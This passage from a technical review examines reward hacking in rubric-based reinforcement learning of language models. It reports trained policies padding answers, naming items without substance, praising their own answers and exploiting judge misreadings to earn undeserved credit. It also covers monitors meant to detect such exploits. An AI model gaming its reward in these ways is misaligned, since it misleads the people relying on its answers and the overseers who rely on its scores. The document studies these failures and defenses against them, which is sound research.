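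The size of the drop depends on which model measures it. It is 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, and only 8 with Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with individual physicians almost as well as they agree with each other, so 28 points is a reasonable but rough estimate.

Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is

$$E[r]=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

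where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the policy meets criterion *i*. Raising any *p<sub>i</sub>* by a tenth earns a tenth of that criterion's share of the weight. If deciding how urgent a case is and reminding the patient to drink water have equal weights, the reminder is the better investment, because the policy already knows how to give it.

The researchers checked this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. They measured how each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 0 to 100:

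| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Mention only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Rewording changes the score by about a point, so differences of that size are probably noise. Under the weighted sum, dropping the most important advice lowers the score by no more than that, and recommending a risky test doesn't lower it at all. Naming a drug or a condition without saying anything useful about it raises the score by seven points. In another test, adding correct material meant to fall outside every criterion raised the score by 22.7 points, probably because some of it matched a criterion anyway.

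### Making criteria count only together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each prompt's criteria into two to five broader dimensions before training starts. Each dimension has the combined weight of its criteria and counts only if the response meets all of them. With the bicarbonate rubric, this gives different scores to the two responses in the first section that both scored 0.81, one with the dose but no patient data and the other with patient data but no dose.

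| Group | Weight | Dose, no patient data | Patient data, no dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula, steps and recommended dose | 2.7 | met | failed |
| Reason for partial correction, risks of overcorrection | 1.6 | met | met |
| Blood values and base deficit | 1.0 | failed | met |
| **Score with separate criteria** | | **0.81** | **0.81** |
| **Score with groups** | | **0.81** | **0.49** |

With groups, leaving out the dose costs 2.7 points instead of 1.0, and nothing in the other groups can replace them.

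Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. If the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, raising *p<sub>i</sub>* now earns

$$\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

per unit, where *W<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of the group, *W* is the total weight, and the product covers the other criteria in the group. Suppose the policy is 90% likely to meet each of the other two criteria in the dose group. Stating the dose is then worth 2.7/5.3 × 0.81 = 0.41, about twice its value under the sum. If the policy is only 20% likely to meet each of them, stating the dose is worth 0.02.

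A response that mixes bicarbonate with calcium would still score 1.0, since grouping doesn't add new checks. ProRubric therefore has the language model rewrite each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, which names a mistake that fails the whole dimension. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the model groups 32 criteria into four dimensions, and an answer fails the emergency dimension if it presents the situation as non-urgent. These clauses can close some coverage gaps, but only for mistakes that the language model names in advance.

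The researchers trained policies with several versions of the reward, three times each:

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, penalty for changing too much | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
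| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost and had higher coverage than the weighted sum. Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 points, so most of the benefit came from the grouping. Without its failure clauses, ProRubric scored 2.3 points lower. Adjusting the weighted sum to triple the value of critical criteria, remove duplicates and penalise needless tests made no difference, which suggests that better weights alone can't fix a weighted sum.

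Implicit aggregation, in the last row of the table, worked as well as ProRubric in medicine without any regrouping, and slightly better on the larger Qwen3-8B (47.6 against 45.8). This fits the results from Gunjal and colleagues, whose policies also did better with implicit aggregation.

The experiment shows that changing only how the criteria combine can change the outcome, which is stronger evidence than Mahmoud and colleagues have for the imbalance toward presence-based criteria. But the two explanations are compatible, because compensation requires easy points and a list of 30 presence-based criteria offers many. Every policy that learned much from the rubric, including ProRubric's, still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers attribute this to scores still being summed across dimensions, which rewards adding material.

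The table of edits also gives reason to doubt that grouping works mainly by penalizing answers that omit the key recommendation. Deleting that recommendation lowered the score by only 0.8 points with groups, no more than when the points were simply summed. One possible reason is that most of the untrained model's answers already failed the group containing the recommendation, so deleting it didn't change their scores. The clearest effect of grouping in these tests was that naming an item no longer earned points.

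### Where the damage did not appear

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeats the experiment in three other domains. Two judges compared the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored appropriateness, this time on four fixed criteria for all domains: whether the response addresses the main request first, suits the user's circumstances, leaves out unhelpful or repetitive material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

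| Domain | Untrained model preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | Untrained model preferred, GPT-5.6-luna (%) | Change in appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 | +16.0 |

The percentages leave out ties and pairs where the judge changed its mind when the order of the responses changed.

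In writing, all three measures favour the trained model. In dialogue, both judges prefer it, though GPT-5.6-luna does so only narrowly. Appropriateness falls, mostly because the responses contain more unhelpful material, but the improvements seem to outweigh this in the judges' verdicts. In science, the judges disagree completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers the more complete answers despite their redundancy, while GPT-5.6-luna does not.

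Having many criteria that check whether something is present doesn't always lead to a worse model. The rubrics for medicine, dialogue and writing all have about 27 to 32 criteria, nearly all of them positive, yet the results range from a collapse to a clear improvement. Part of the reason may be that extra detail can improve a story, but in medical advice it can make it harder for a worried parent to find the instruction to call a doctor. The type of criterion also matters. In medicine, naming an item without discussing it earned about a third as much as adding real substance, while in writing it earned almost nothing. The paper does not establish why writing improves.

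### Do the judges just prefer shorter answers?

Trained models write much longer responses, so a judge that penalizes length would prefer the untrained model even if the trained model's content were just as good. This objection is serious because Mahmoud and colleagues, who call their comparison "rubric-free", told the judges to rate the five fixed qualities in the table above, including conciseness and relevance. They also told the judges to score a response with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The overall preference for the untrained model partly reflects these instructions.

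The separate ratings are more informative. A judge that simply penalized length would probably have rated the longer responses lower on everything, but completeness went up and safety hardly changed. The lower rating for factual correctness is harder to interpret, because the scale counts false claims instead of measuring their proportion. A response three times as long can be just as accurate per claim and still get a lower rating. For a doctor treating the patient with acidosis, the count is probably the better measure, because extra correct facts that nobody asked for don't make up for a false statement about calcium.

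*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the objection by halving the length limit, which made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. Length alone can't explain ProRubric's advantage. Its answers were longer than these shortened ones and still scored almost 10 points higher. When both policies had the same limit of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) per answer, ProRubric also beat the weighted sum in 83% of the decided medical comparisons.

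The paper nevertheless goes too far when it calls length "the vehicle, not the cause", because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. If an emergency referral is already hard to find in 6,800 characters, cutting the answer to that length from 11,700 wouldn't help much. Among the weighted-sum runs in the table, only the one with a penalty for changing too much kept its answers close to the original length. It also kept most of its appropriateness, but it learned little from the rubric, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of learning from the rubric.

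Judges without a rubric don't always prefer shorter answers either. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, even though those answers almost never passed its own test for leaving out unhelpful material. A general dislike of long answers therefore can't explain its preferences in medicine, though it might explain GPT-5.6-luna's.

### Would a general rubric have held up?

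Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to rate five qualities, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used four fixed criteria. Both sets are in effect general rubrics, and both revealed problems that the per-prompt rubrics missed. But neither study trained a policy to score well on its general criteria, so neither shows whether training would exploit them too if developers used them as rewards.

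A policy can exploit a judge's errors even if they are rare on ordinary responses, and the panel may make such errors too. General criteria for conciseness and relevance would probably have prevented the 11,000-character answers, but the policy might have exploited a different weakness, for example by writing short, confident answers with plausible errors.

Most developers also can't afford to use the panel's three frontier models on every training response, so a cheaper judge would have to detect the calcium error.

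Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy on a general rubric, but their only medical test of it was HealthBench, where the policy from Mahmoud and colleagues also improved. If the panel used no per-prompt rubric and compared the general-rubric policy with the model it started from, this would show whether correctness, completeness and concision improve or get worse when a cheaper judge rewards them directly.

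In one training run by Ryu and colleagues, the reward depends on whether a judge prefers the policy's response overall to one from the untrained model. This comes closer to testing general criteria alone, but the judge also takes rubric coverage into account.

The best available hint comes from the run in which the judge gave one rating for the whole checklist. The judge could lower that rating for padding or errors that no criterion mentioned, so the reward also reflected its general sense of quality. Appropriateness still fell from 54.1 to 36.7, and answers grew to 10,700 characters. However, the judge saw the per-prompt checklist, which may have encouraged it to reward coverage.

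## How much exploitation comes from the judge misreading the criteria?

Specific criteria make grading easier, especially for small judges. In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge using per-prompt rubrics scored 26.7%, while one trained with GPT-4o-mini giving plain ratings scored 25.3%.

Those scores describe finished policies. They don't show how much of the reward in training came from responses that the judge misread.

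### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. At checkpoints 25 updates apart, the training judge and the panel of three frontier models graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts in each domain. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, and calculated what share of them, by weight, the whole panel rejected:

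$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the training judge has newly credited the criterion, and *J* is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Suppose the judge newly credits the bicarbonate rubric's criteria for the dose (weight 1.0), the patient's blood values (0.7) and the reason for a partial correction (0.7), and all three panel models reject only the last. The rate is then 0.7/2.4, or 29%.

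| Training judge | Domain | Wrongly credited before training (% of all verdicts) | Exploitation rate in training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 10.3 | 39, rising to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 19.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 4.8 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 5.5 | 19–28, no upward trend |

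By the end of the weak-judge runs, the panel considered about two thirds of the newly credited weight in medicine and three quarters in science undeserved. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the same weak judge, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. These larger policies earned more reward from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but they exploited the weak judge at much the same rate.

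The paper concludes that a strong judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. But the exploitation rate for the strong judge in medicine may be little more than its ordinary error rate. The untrained model's responses met 29.2% of the medical criteria by weight. A judge that wrongly credits 4.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejects 3.2% would credit about 30.8%, and about a sixth of those credits would be mistakes. A policy that had learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses could produce a rate in the observed range. The same calculation for the weak judge gives about a third, slightly below its starting rate of 39% and far below 65%. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from other prompts and count disagreements with the panel's majority instead of its unanimous verdict.

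The rise in the exploitation rate under the weak judge is also ambiguous. Suppose that of 100 units of newly credited weight, 61 are deserved and 39 are not. If the policy later has less left to learn and earns only 21 deserved units, the same 39 undeserved units make up 65% of the total. The rate would have risen as far as it did in medicine without any increase in exploitation. The reward curves suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The training judge's reward kept climbing almost to the end of the run while the panel's levelled off, so undeserved credit must have been accumulating.

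HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1 with the physicians' rubrics, gives a separate check on the medical runs:

| Update | Weak judge: panel's reward (%) | Weak judge: HealthBench (%) | Strong judge: HealthBench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

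With the weak judge, the policy's score peaks at update 200 and then declines. The paper reports that the policy lost 25% of its improvement, but the loss calculated from the printed scores is 19%. With the strong judge, the scores level off after update 350, although the main text describes continued improvement up to the final checkpoint. Both runs end well above their starting point on this benchmark, so the weak judge mainly prevented further improvement.

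The analysis so far assumes that the panel is the better judge, but its advantage looks smaller when the judges' grades are checked against those of medical and science experts. On macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-4o-mini scored lowest, but only by three to seven points. Experts might therefore have given some of the credit that the panel judged undeserved.

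### How much of the damage is the judge's?

The two training judges allow a rough estimate. When judges rated overall quality from 1 to 7 without a rubric, the medical policy lost 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31. (These seem to be GPT-5.4's ratings alone, which would explain why they differ slightly from the panel averages in the last section.)

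Replacing the weak judge with the strong one therefore removed nearly three fifths of the damage in medicine and four fifths in science. The strong judge also misreads some criteria, so the share due to judge errors could be higher. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a second run might have given a different result.

Judge errors and coverage gaps are also harder to separate than these fractions suggest, because a lenient judge can increase the reward from exploiting a coverage gap. Medical responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one. If the judge gives credit for loosely related statements, each extra paragraph is more likely to earn some reward.

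### What the judge gets wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence about why the training judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted the cases into types. The examples below are invented, using criteria from the bicarbonate rubric:

| Error | Share (%) | Criterion | Response that the judge wrongly credits |
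| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0 | Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 | Uses only the weight and pH |
| Crediting something the response never states | 34.6 | Explains why the first correction is only partial | Recommends a partial correction without giving a reason |
| Matching imprecisely | 29.4 | Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Says that bicarbonate can have side effects |

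The largest subtype, 32.9% of all cases, is passing a response that meets only one half of a two-part criterion. The grading instructions already told the judge to pass a criterion only if the response met every part of it, so a clearer instruction may not help much. Long rubrics may not explain much of the careless reading, although the judge graded a prompt's whole rubric in one call. When the researchers had the graders assess each medical criterion separately in their comparison with experts, agreement changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

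The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The mix also changed little during training and was similar in both domains. The paper suggests that these errors reflect general limits of rubric grading rather than blind spots of one model. But the way GPT-5.4 describes errors may have made the cases look more alike, since it was told to diagnose each one in a single sentence without mentioning the subject matter.

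All three errors reward a response that comes close to meeting a criterion but doesn't. This may help explain an earlier result from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by seven points. The paper attributes the increase to the way a weighted sum adds up criteria, but a judge that accepts a passing mention as an explanation would also cause it.

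### When to stop training

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three frontier models to grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's probabilities. At each checkpoint, they sample ten responses per prompt with the rubric in the policy's instructions. They then calculate the probability the policy assigns to each response with and without the rubric.

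Suppose the policy gives the token "150" a probability of 0.5 when it can see the bicarbonate rubric and 0.1 when it can't. The difference in log-probability is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.3, the difference shrinks to −0.51. If the average difference over all tokens and responses moves closer to zero, the policy has learned to write without the rubric more as it would with it.

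In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing and the panel's reward stopped rising midway through training, but the training judge's reward did not indicate that training should stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the gap and the panel's reward peaked at the same update for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 updates apart for the 32-billion-parameter policy.

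The researchers checked two other explanations for the narrowing gap. The policy might have become worse at using a rubric, but its responses with the rubric kept scoring well. Longer, more formulaic responses might also be easier to predict, but responses lengthened most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stalled.

For these runs, though, the choice of when to stop made little difference. On the panel's reward, the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint, and the one chosen by the training judge's reward scored 0.45% to 1.81% below it. The signal also can't reveal a coverage gap, because it treats the rubric as the target. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still closing at the last checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have kept training even though the panel, judging without a rubric, mostly preferred the untrained model.

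### Planting a bias in the judge

Judges make many errors in an ordinary training run, so it is hard to trace a policy's habit to one of them. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues therefore added one known bias per run. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, and a Qwen3.5-27B judge scored each response between 0 and 1 against the criteria supplied with the prompts. A second copy of the judge checked for one feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it found that feature. The researchers used the first score as a reference to see when the policy began to collect the bonus without improving.

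They planted preferences for certain words (such as "empower", or closings with "feel free"), a rigid three-part structure, a warm closing, and self-praise, such as a note assuring the user that the answer meets every requirement. They tested each preference on HealthBench, which has per-prompt rubrics, and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with constraints. The onset is the update at which the bonus had clearly pulled the reward away from the reference score and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses. The last column gives the trained policy's score on HealthBench or, for VerInstruct, on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions.

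| Dataset | Planted preference | Onset (update) | Test score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Three-part structure | never | – |
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 301 | 27.3 |
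| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing | never | – |

Before training, the policy scored 42.8% on HealthBench and 31.7% on IFBench. Self-praise took the longest to emerge, then reduced performance the most on both datasets. The other two exploits on HealthBench cancelled out most of the benefit of training but still left the policy slightly better than it started. On VerInstruct, every exploit left it worse than it started.

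Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tends to appear in good responses. In the first 60 updates, the odds of a response containing self-praise were only about half as high among successful responses as among unsuccessful ones, while the other features had odds ratios between 0.86 and 1.09. But there were only six runs, and the reruns with different bonuses undermine the pattern. With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the policy found the three-part structure on VerInstruct much later than the favoured words on HealthBench, even though the structure had a higher odds ratio. Wang and colleagues still describe the relationship as consistent at every bonus size.

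Features that are harder to produce seem to spread more slowly after the policy finds them. When the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the three-part structure in 66% of attempts and each of the others in 95% to 100%. The three-part structure was also the only exploit that spread slowly.

Increasing the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 had less effect than one might expect. It moved the onset for the favoured words on HealthBench from update 133 to update 70, but barely changed how quickly the three-part structure spread on VerInstruct. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains part of this.

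Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could find the onset from the training logs, without access to the bonus or the reference score. Their best version compared early and late responses, guessed what had changed and narrowed down when. Its estimates missed the reference onsets by 20 updates on average, and most of that error came from the slow three-part structure. A simpler monitor that examined 16 fixed checkpoints missed half of the cases. The test excluded the two runs in which the policy never found the bias, so every run contained an exploit and the results can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Repeated words and self-praise are also easier to spot in a log than a response that covers only one half of a two-part criterion, which looks like any other response.

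### Checking values with a program

Some criteria require a specific value, which a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for questions about images. A language model extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the target. If the target is a list of three part numbers and the response names two, the program detects the missing one, whereas a lenient judge might accept the list. A judge still grades criteria that require interpretation. Programs could check 61% of the criteria in the data the researchers used to train their grading model.

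The grading model never sees the image, and it doesn't see the target value when it extracts a value from the response. If it saw either, it might fill in the correct value even when the response doesn't contain it. Rubric writers also weren't allowed to turn a complex judgement into a yes/no value for a program to check, because the grading model would still be making the judgement.

To test the method, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 faulty responses. Some discussed the problem without giving a final answer, and some gave a plausible wrong one. The adversarial ones tried to earn credit by other means, such as claiming that a long formula simplifies to the expected result. The table shows how often the grading model gave undeserved credit:

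| Grading method | Accuracy, ordinary responses (%) | False credit, no final answer (%) | False credit, plausible but wrong (%) | False credit, adversarial (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Without the program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Targets visible to the extractor | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |

The program helps mainly on the faulty responses that a policy might learn to write. It hardly changes accuracy on ordinary responses, so a developer who tested only those would conclude that it adds nothing.

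The full method still had high error rates on adversarial responses, giving false credit on 21.4% of the criteria that used a program and 13.7% of those that used a judge. A program can compare two values correctly and still pass a response if the extractor supplied a value that the response never stated. Much of the method's accuracy on ordinary responses came from training the grading model on labels from stronger models, which raised accuracy from 71.7% to 95.0%.

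Policies trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded only for correct final answers. But Yu and colleagues didn't train a policy on the same rubrics using only a judge, so the gain doesn't measure how much exploitation the program prevented. In the bicarbonate rubric, a program could check the figures 780 and 150, but a judge would still have to decide whether the response explains the partial correction.

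### A second opinion on a small run

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tried a simpler check, grading the trained policy with a different judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 instructions with about seven expert-written criteria each, using Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. Their rubric-grading software scores each criterion in a separate call by default. On 81 held-out instructions, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses from the model before and after training, the gain was 0.023 instead of 0.039, too small to distinguish from chance.

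The difference may have causes other than exploitation of Gemini's errors. The researchers had picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 instructions, so the first gain was probably inflated by luck. The second judge also graded different responses, as the paper acknowledges. Having both judges grade the same responses would have isolated the effect of the judge. The responses became a third shorter, so the policy didn't earn its higher score by padding them.

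### Narrow criteria and broad ones

Narrow criteria seem to leave a judge less room for interpretation. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash grade research reports against 931 expert-written criteria. The two judges disagreed on 14% to 15% of verdicts for criteria about listing items or covering a topic in depth, and on 27.9% for criteria about critical analysis. Most general criteria are more like the ones about critical analysis.

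A judge can also systematically misread a broad criterion, even one that sounds simple. In another of their tests, with 100 model-written chats, Gemini-3-Flash recognised 70% of the responses labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. A judge with that weakness would rarely enforce a general rubric's concision criterion.

Per-prompt rubrics require many more verdicts than general rubrics. If a judge wrongly credits 10% of criteria, a 26-item rubric produces an average of 2.6 false credits per response, and a four-item rubric produces 0.4. With equal weights, the false credits add a tenth of the maximum reward on average in both cases, because each item in the longer rubric is worth less. But more verdicts give the policy more chances to find a criterion that it can almost meet.

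The judge errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found recur across prompts, as do the habitual errors of a rubric generator. A policy can learn to mention a topic loosely or to state a conclusion without its reason, and earn undeserved credit under thousands of different rubrics. Separate criteria for each prompt therefore protect less against judge errors than their variety suggests.

Per-prompt rubrics have the advantage that they can contain target values, such as a dose or date, which a program can check. A general rubric can't include these because no single dose or date is correct for every prompt.

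The head-to-head comparisons described earlier don't include exploitation rates, so they can't show whether a judge's errors are easier to exploit under one kind of rubric than the other. The planted biases can't show this either, because Wang and colleagues added the bonus after the judge had applied the criteria, so neither kind of rubric could have reduced it.

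## Does adding general criteria to per-prompt rubrics prevent exploitation?

Per-prompt and general criteria miss different faults, so several developers combine them. They add a few general criteria to every per-prompt rubric to penalise faults that could occur in any answer. For example, a general criterion against dangerous claims would apply to the advice to mix bicarbonate with calcium.

### The exploits that prompted universal criteria

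*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* adds a universal criterion to stop policies from writing overviews, which can touch on most items in a checklist without doing the task. The criterion requires a response to "directly address the request without excessive or off-topic information" and to match the context in tone, "whether it requires professionalism, friendliness, formality, or neutrality".

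The universal criterion has the maximum importance of 100, but its share of the reward depends on the rest of the list. In the checklist about dyspraxia and the fire service, the other weights total 420, so the universal criterion would make up 100 of 520 points, or 19%. In the Spanish translation checklist, with only two other items, it would make up a third. It therefore has the least influence on complicated requests, where an overview can touch on the most items.

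The paper doesn't compare training with and without the criterion, so its effect is unknown. The judge's instructions also repeat both demands for every item it scores, which may have influenced all the scores, but they tell the judge to ignore qualities the item doesn't imply.

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of adding general criteria. The researchers trained a reward model to read written principles along with a response and give a single score. For each training prompt, their program drew three principles at random from a fixed list. The policy learned three habits that raised its score: giving high-level advice instead of a concrete solution, praising its own answer, and over-explaining, such as following a solved maths problem with similar examples. The researchers wrote one principle against each habit and added all three to the reward model's instructions,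 without retraining it. Their judgement that the additions were "markedly effective" is qualitative.

Policies learned to give overviews or vague advice under both the general *SALMON* principles and the prompt-specific checklists. Writing separate criteria for each prompt evidently doesn't stop a policy from describing a good answer instead of giving one.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) saw self-praise again when they trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on per-prompt rubrics in *AdvancedIF*. The model's responses included statements such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", and the judge gave them undeserved credit. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One asks for "a clean response without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires the response to finish its last sentence. The reward is 1 if a response meets every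 criterion and 0 otherwise, so a response that fails either of the added criteria gets 0.

The paper claims that the two criteria fully solved the problem, but the evidence is a qualitative comparison with one printed pair of responses. In the example, a kindergarten teacher wants up to five jokes about numbers, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The policy trained without the extra criteria explains after each joke which requirements it meets, then revises one joke and reprints the set until the text breaks off. The policy trained with the criteria writes five jokes and stops. Its response is much easier to read but doesn't follow the instruction about fruit and vegetables any better, since all five of its jokes involve them, compared with four of the five in the other policy's first set.

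Another example in the paper suggests that universal criteria also need a competent judge. He and colleagues trained one policy with an off-the-shelf judge, whose agreement with human graders was 0.515 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another with a judge they had fine-tuned on human grades, whose agreement was 0.728. The policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge wrote an invitation to a children's party, counted its exclamation marks, and then rewrote the invitation several times until the text broke off. This response violates both of the added criteria. If that run included them, as the standard set-up does, the weaker judge failed to enforce them.

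In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a rubric from the exploits they had observed. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites their method as an earlier example of a veto-style reward, in which one serious violation cancels the points earned elsewhere.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested Rubicon-Preview, an open-weight model trained with rubric anchors. Rubicon-Preview did better than its starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on several open-ended benchmarks but worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test how well models follow precise instructions. The comparison shows that training can weaken other abilities even when it includes a rubric against exploits. It doesn't isolate that rubric's effect, so it can't show whether the rubric prevented exploits.

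### A weighted item or a veto?

A general criterion can be either another weighted item in the reward sum or a veto. The difference matters when a fault the criterion penalizes helps the policy earn points on other criteria.

The response to the bicarbonate question that scored 0.81 lost points for leaving out most of the patient's blood values and not interpreting the base deficit. If the same response were padded with a page of loosely related material that happened to include both missing items, it would meet all seven criteria. The table shows the reward for each version if the rubric also has a universal criterion against padding and the judge applies it correctly. The last column shows how often the judge would have to detect padding for the padded version to score no higher on average, assuming the judge never mistakes the unpadded version for a padded one.

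| Treatment of padding | Clean response | Padded response | Detection rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No universal criterion | 0.81 | 1.00 | – |
| Universal criterion, weight 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 100% |
| Universal criterion, weight 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 50% |
| Veto | 0.81 | 0 | 19% |

When the universal criterion has a weight of 1.0, the padded response loses exactly as much on it as it gains from the two extra items. In a rubric with 26 equally weighted items, about the average length in RubricHub, meeting one extra item would make up for the violation.

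A veto greatly reduces the reward for padding, but it still depends on the judge recognising that a response is too long. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, Gemini-3-Flash recognised only 14% of the responses labelled too long. At that rate, the padded response would average 0.86 under the veto and still score higher than the clean one.

False alarms also lower rewards more under a veto. If the judge wrongly fails 10% of clean responses, the average reward for clean responses falls by 0.08 under the veto, compared with 0.02 under a weighted criterion with a weight of 1.0.

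A paper on training image generators, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), uses a milder veto:

$$\bar z = z - v\max(z,0)$$

Here *z* is the reward for how much people would prefer the image, and *v* is 1 if any applicable check detects a known exploit and 0 otherwise. A detected exploit reduces a positive reward to zero but leaves a negative one unchanged. An image whose reward is reduced to zero still ranks above one with a negative reward. Passing the checks adds no reward, which the paper argues prevents them from becoming new targets. But an image with an undetected exploit keeps its full reward, so the policy can still benefit from fooling a check.

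Li and colleagues' method looks for exploits while the policy trains and adds a criterion to a prompt's rubric when it finds one. They ran the part that responds to exploits once with the added criteria as vetoes and once with them as ordinary items in a weighted average. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the veto version scored higher on InFoBench (82.9% against 80.8%), on FollowBench's measure of meeting every constraint (64.4% against 63.4%), and on Arena-Hard 2.0 (5.3% against 3.4%). The added criteria were specific to individual prompts, so the result is only indirect evidence about general criteria.

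A veto can do more harm than good if the judge often mistakes acceptable behaviour for an exploit. In the same paper, the judge normally looks for exploits by comparing the policy's best response with a good answer from GPT-4.1. When two stronger models audited its decisions, both agreed with 95.2% of them. Without the GPT-4.1 answer, this fell to 65.3%. The policy trained with these less reliable vetoes scored 77.4% on InFoBench, compared with 81.2% for a policy trained with ordinary per-prompt rubrics and no added criteria. It also did worse on FollowBench, but better on Arena-Hard.

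He et al. also found that strict scoring worked better. Their all-or-nothing reward raised the policy's score on the AdvancedIF benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%, while a reward based on the share of criteria met raised it to only 53.6%. The paper reports 55.7% for an equal mixture of the two, but the mixture's three category scores average 52.8%, which would put it below both other rewards.

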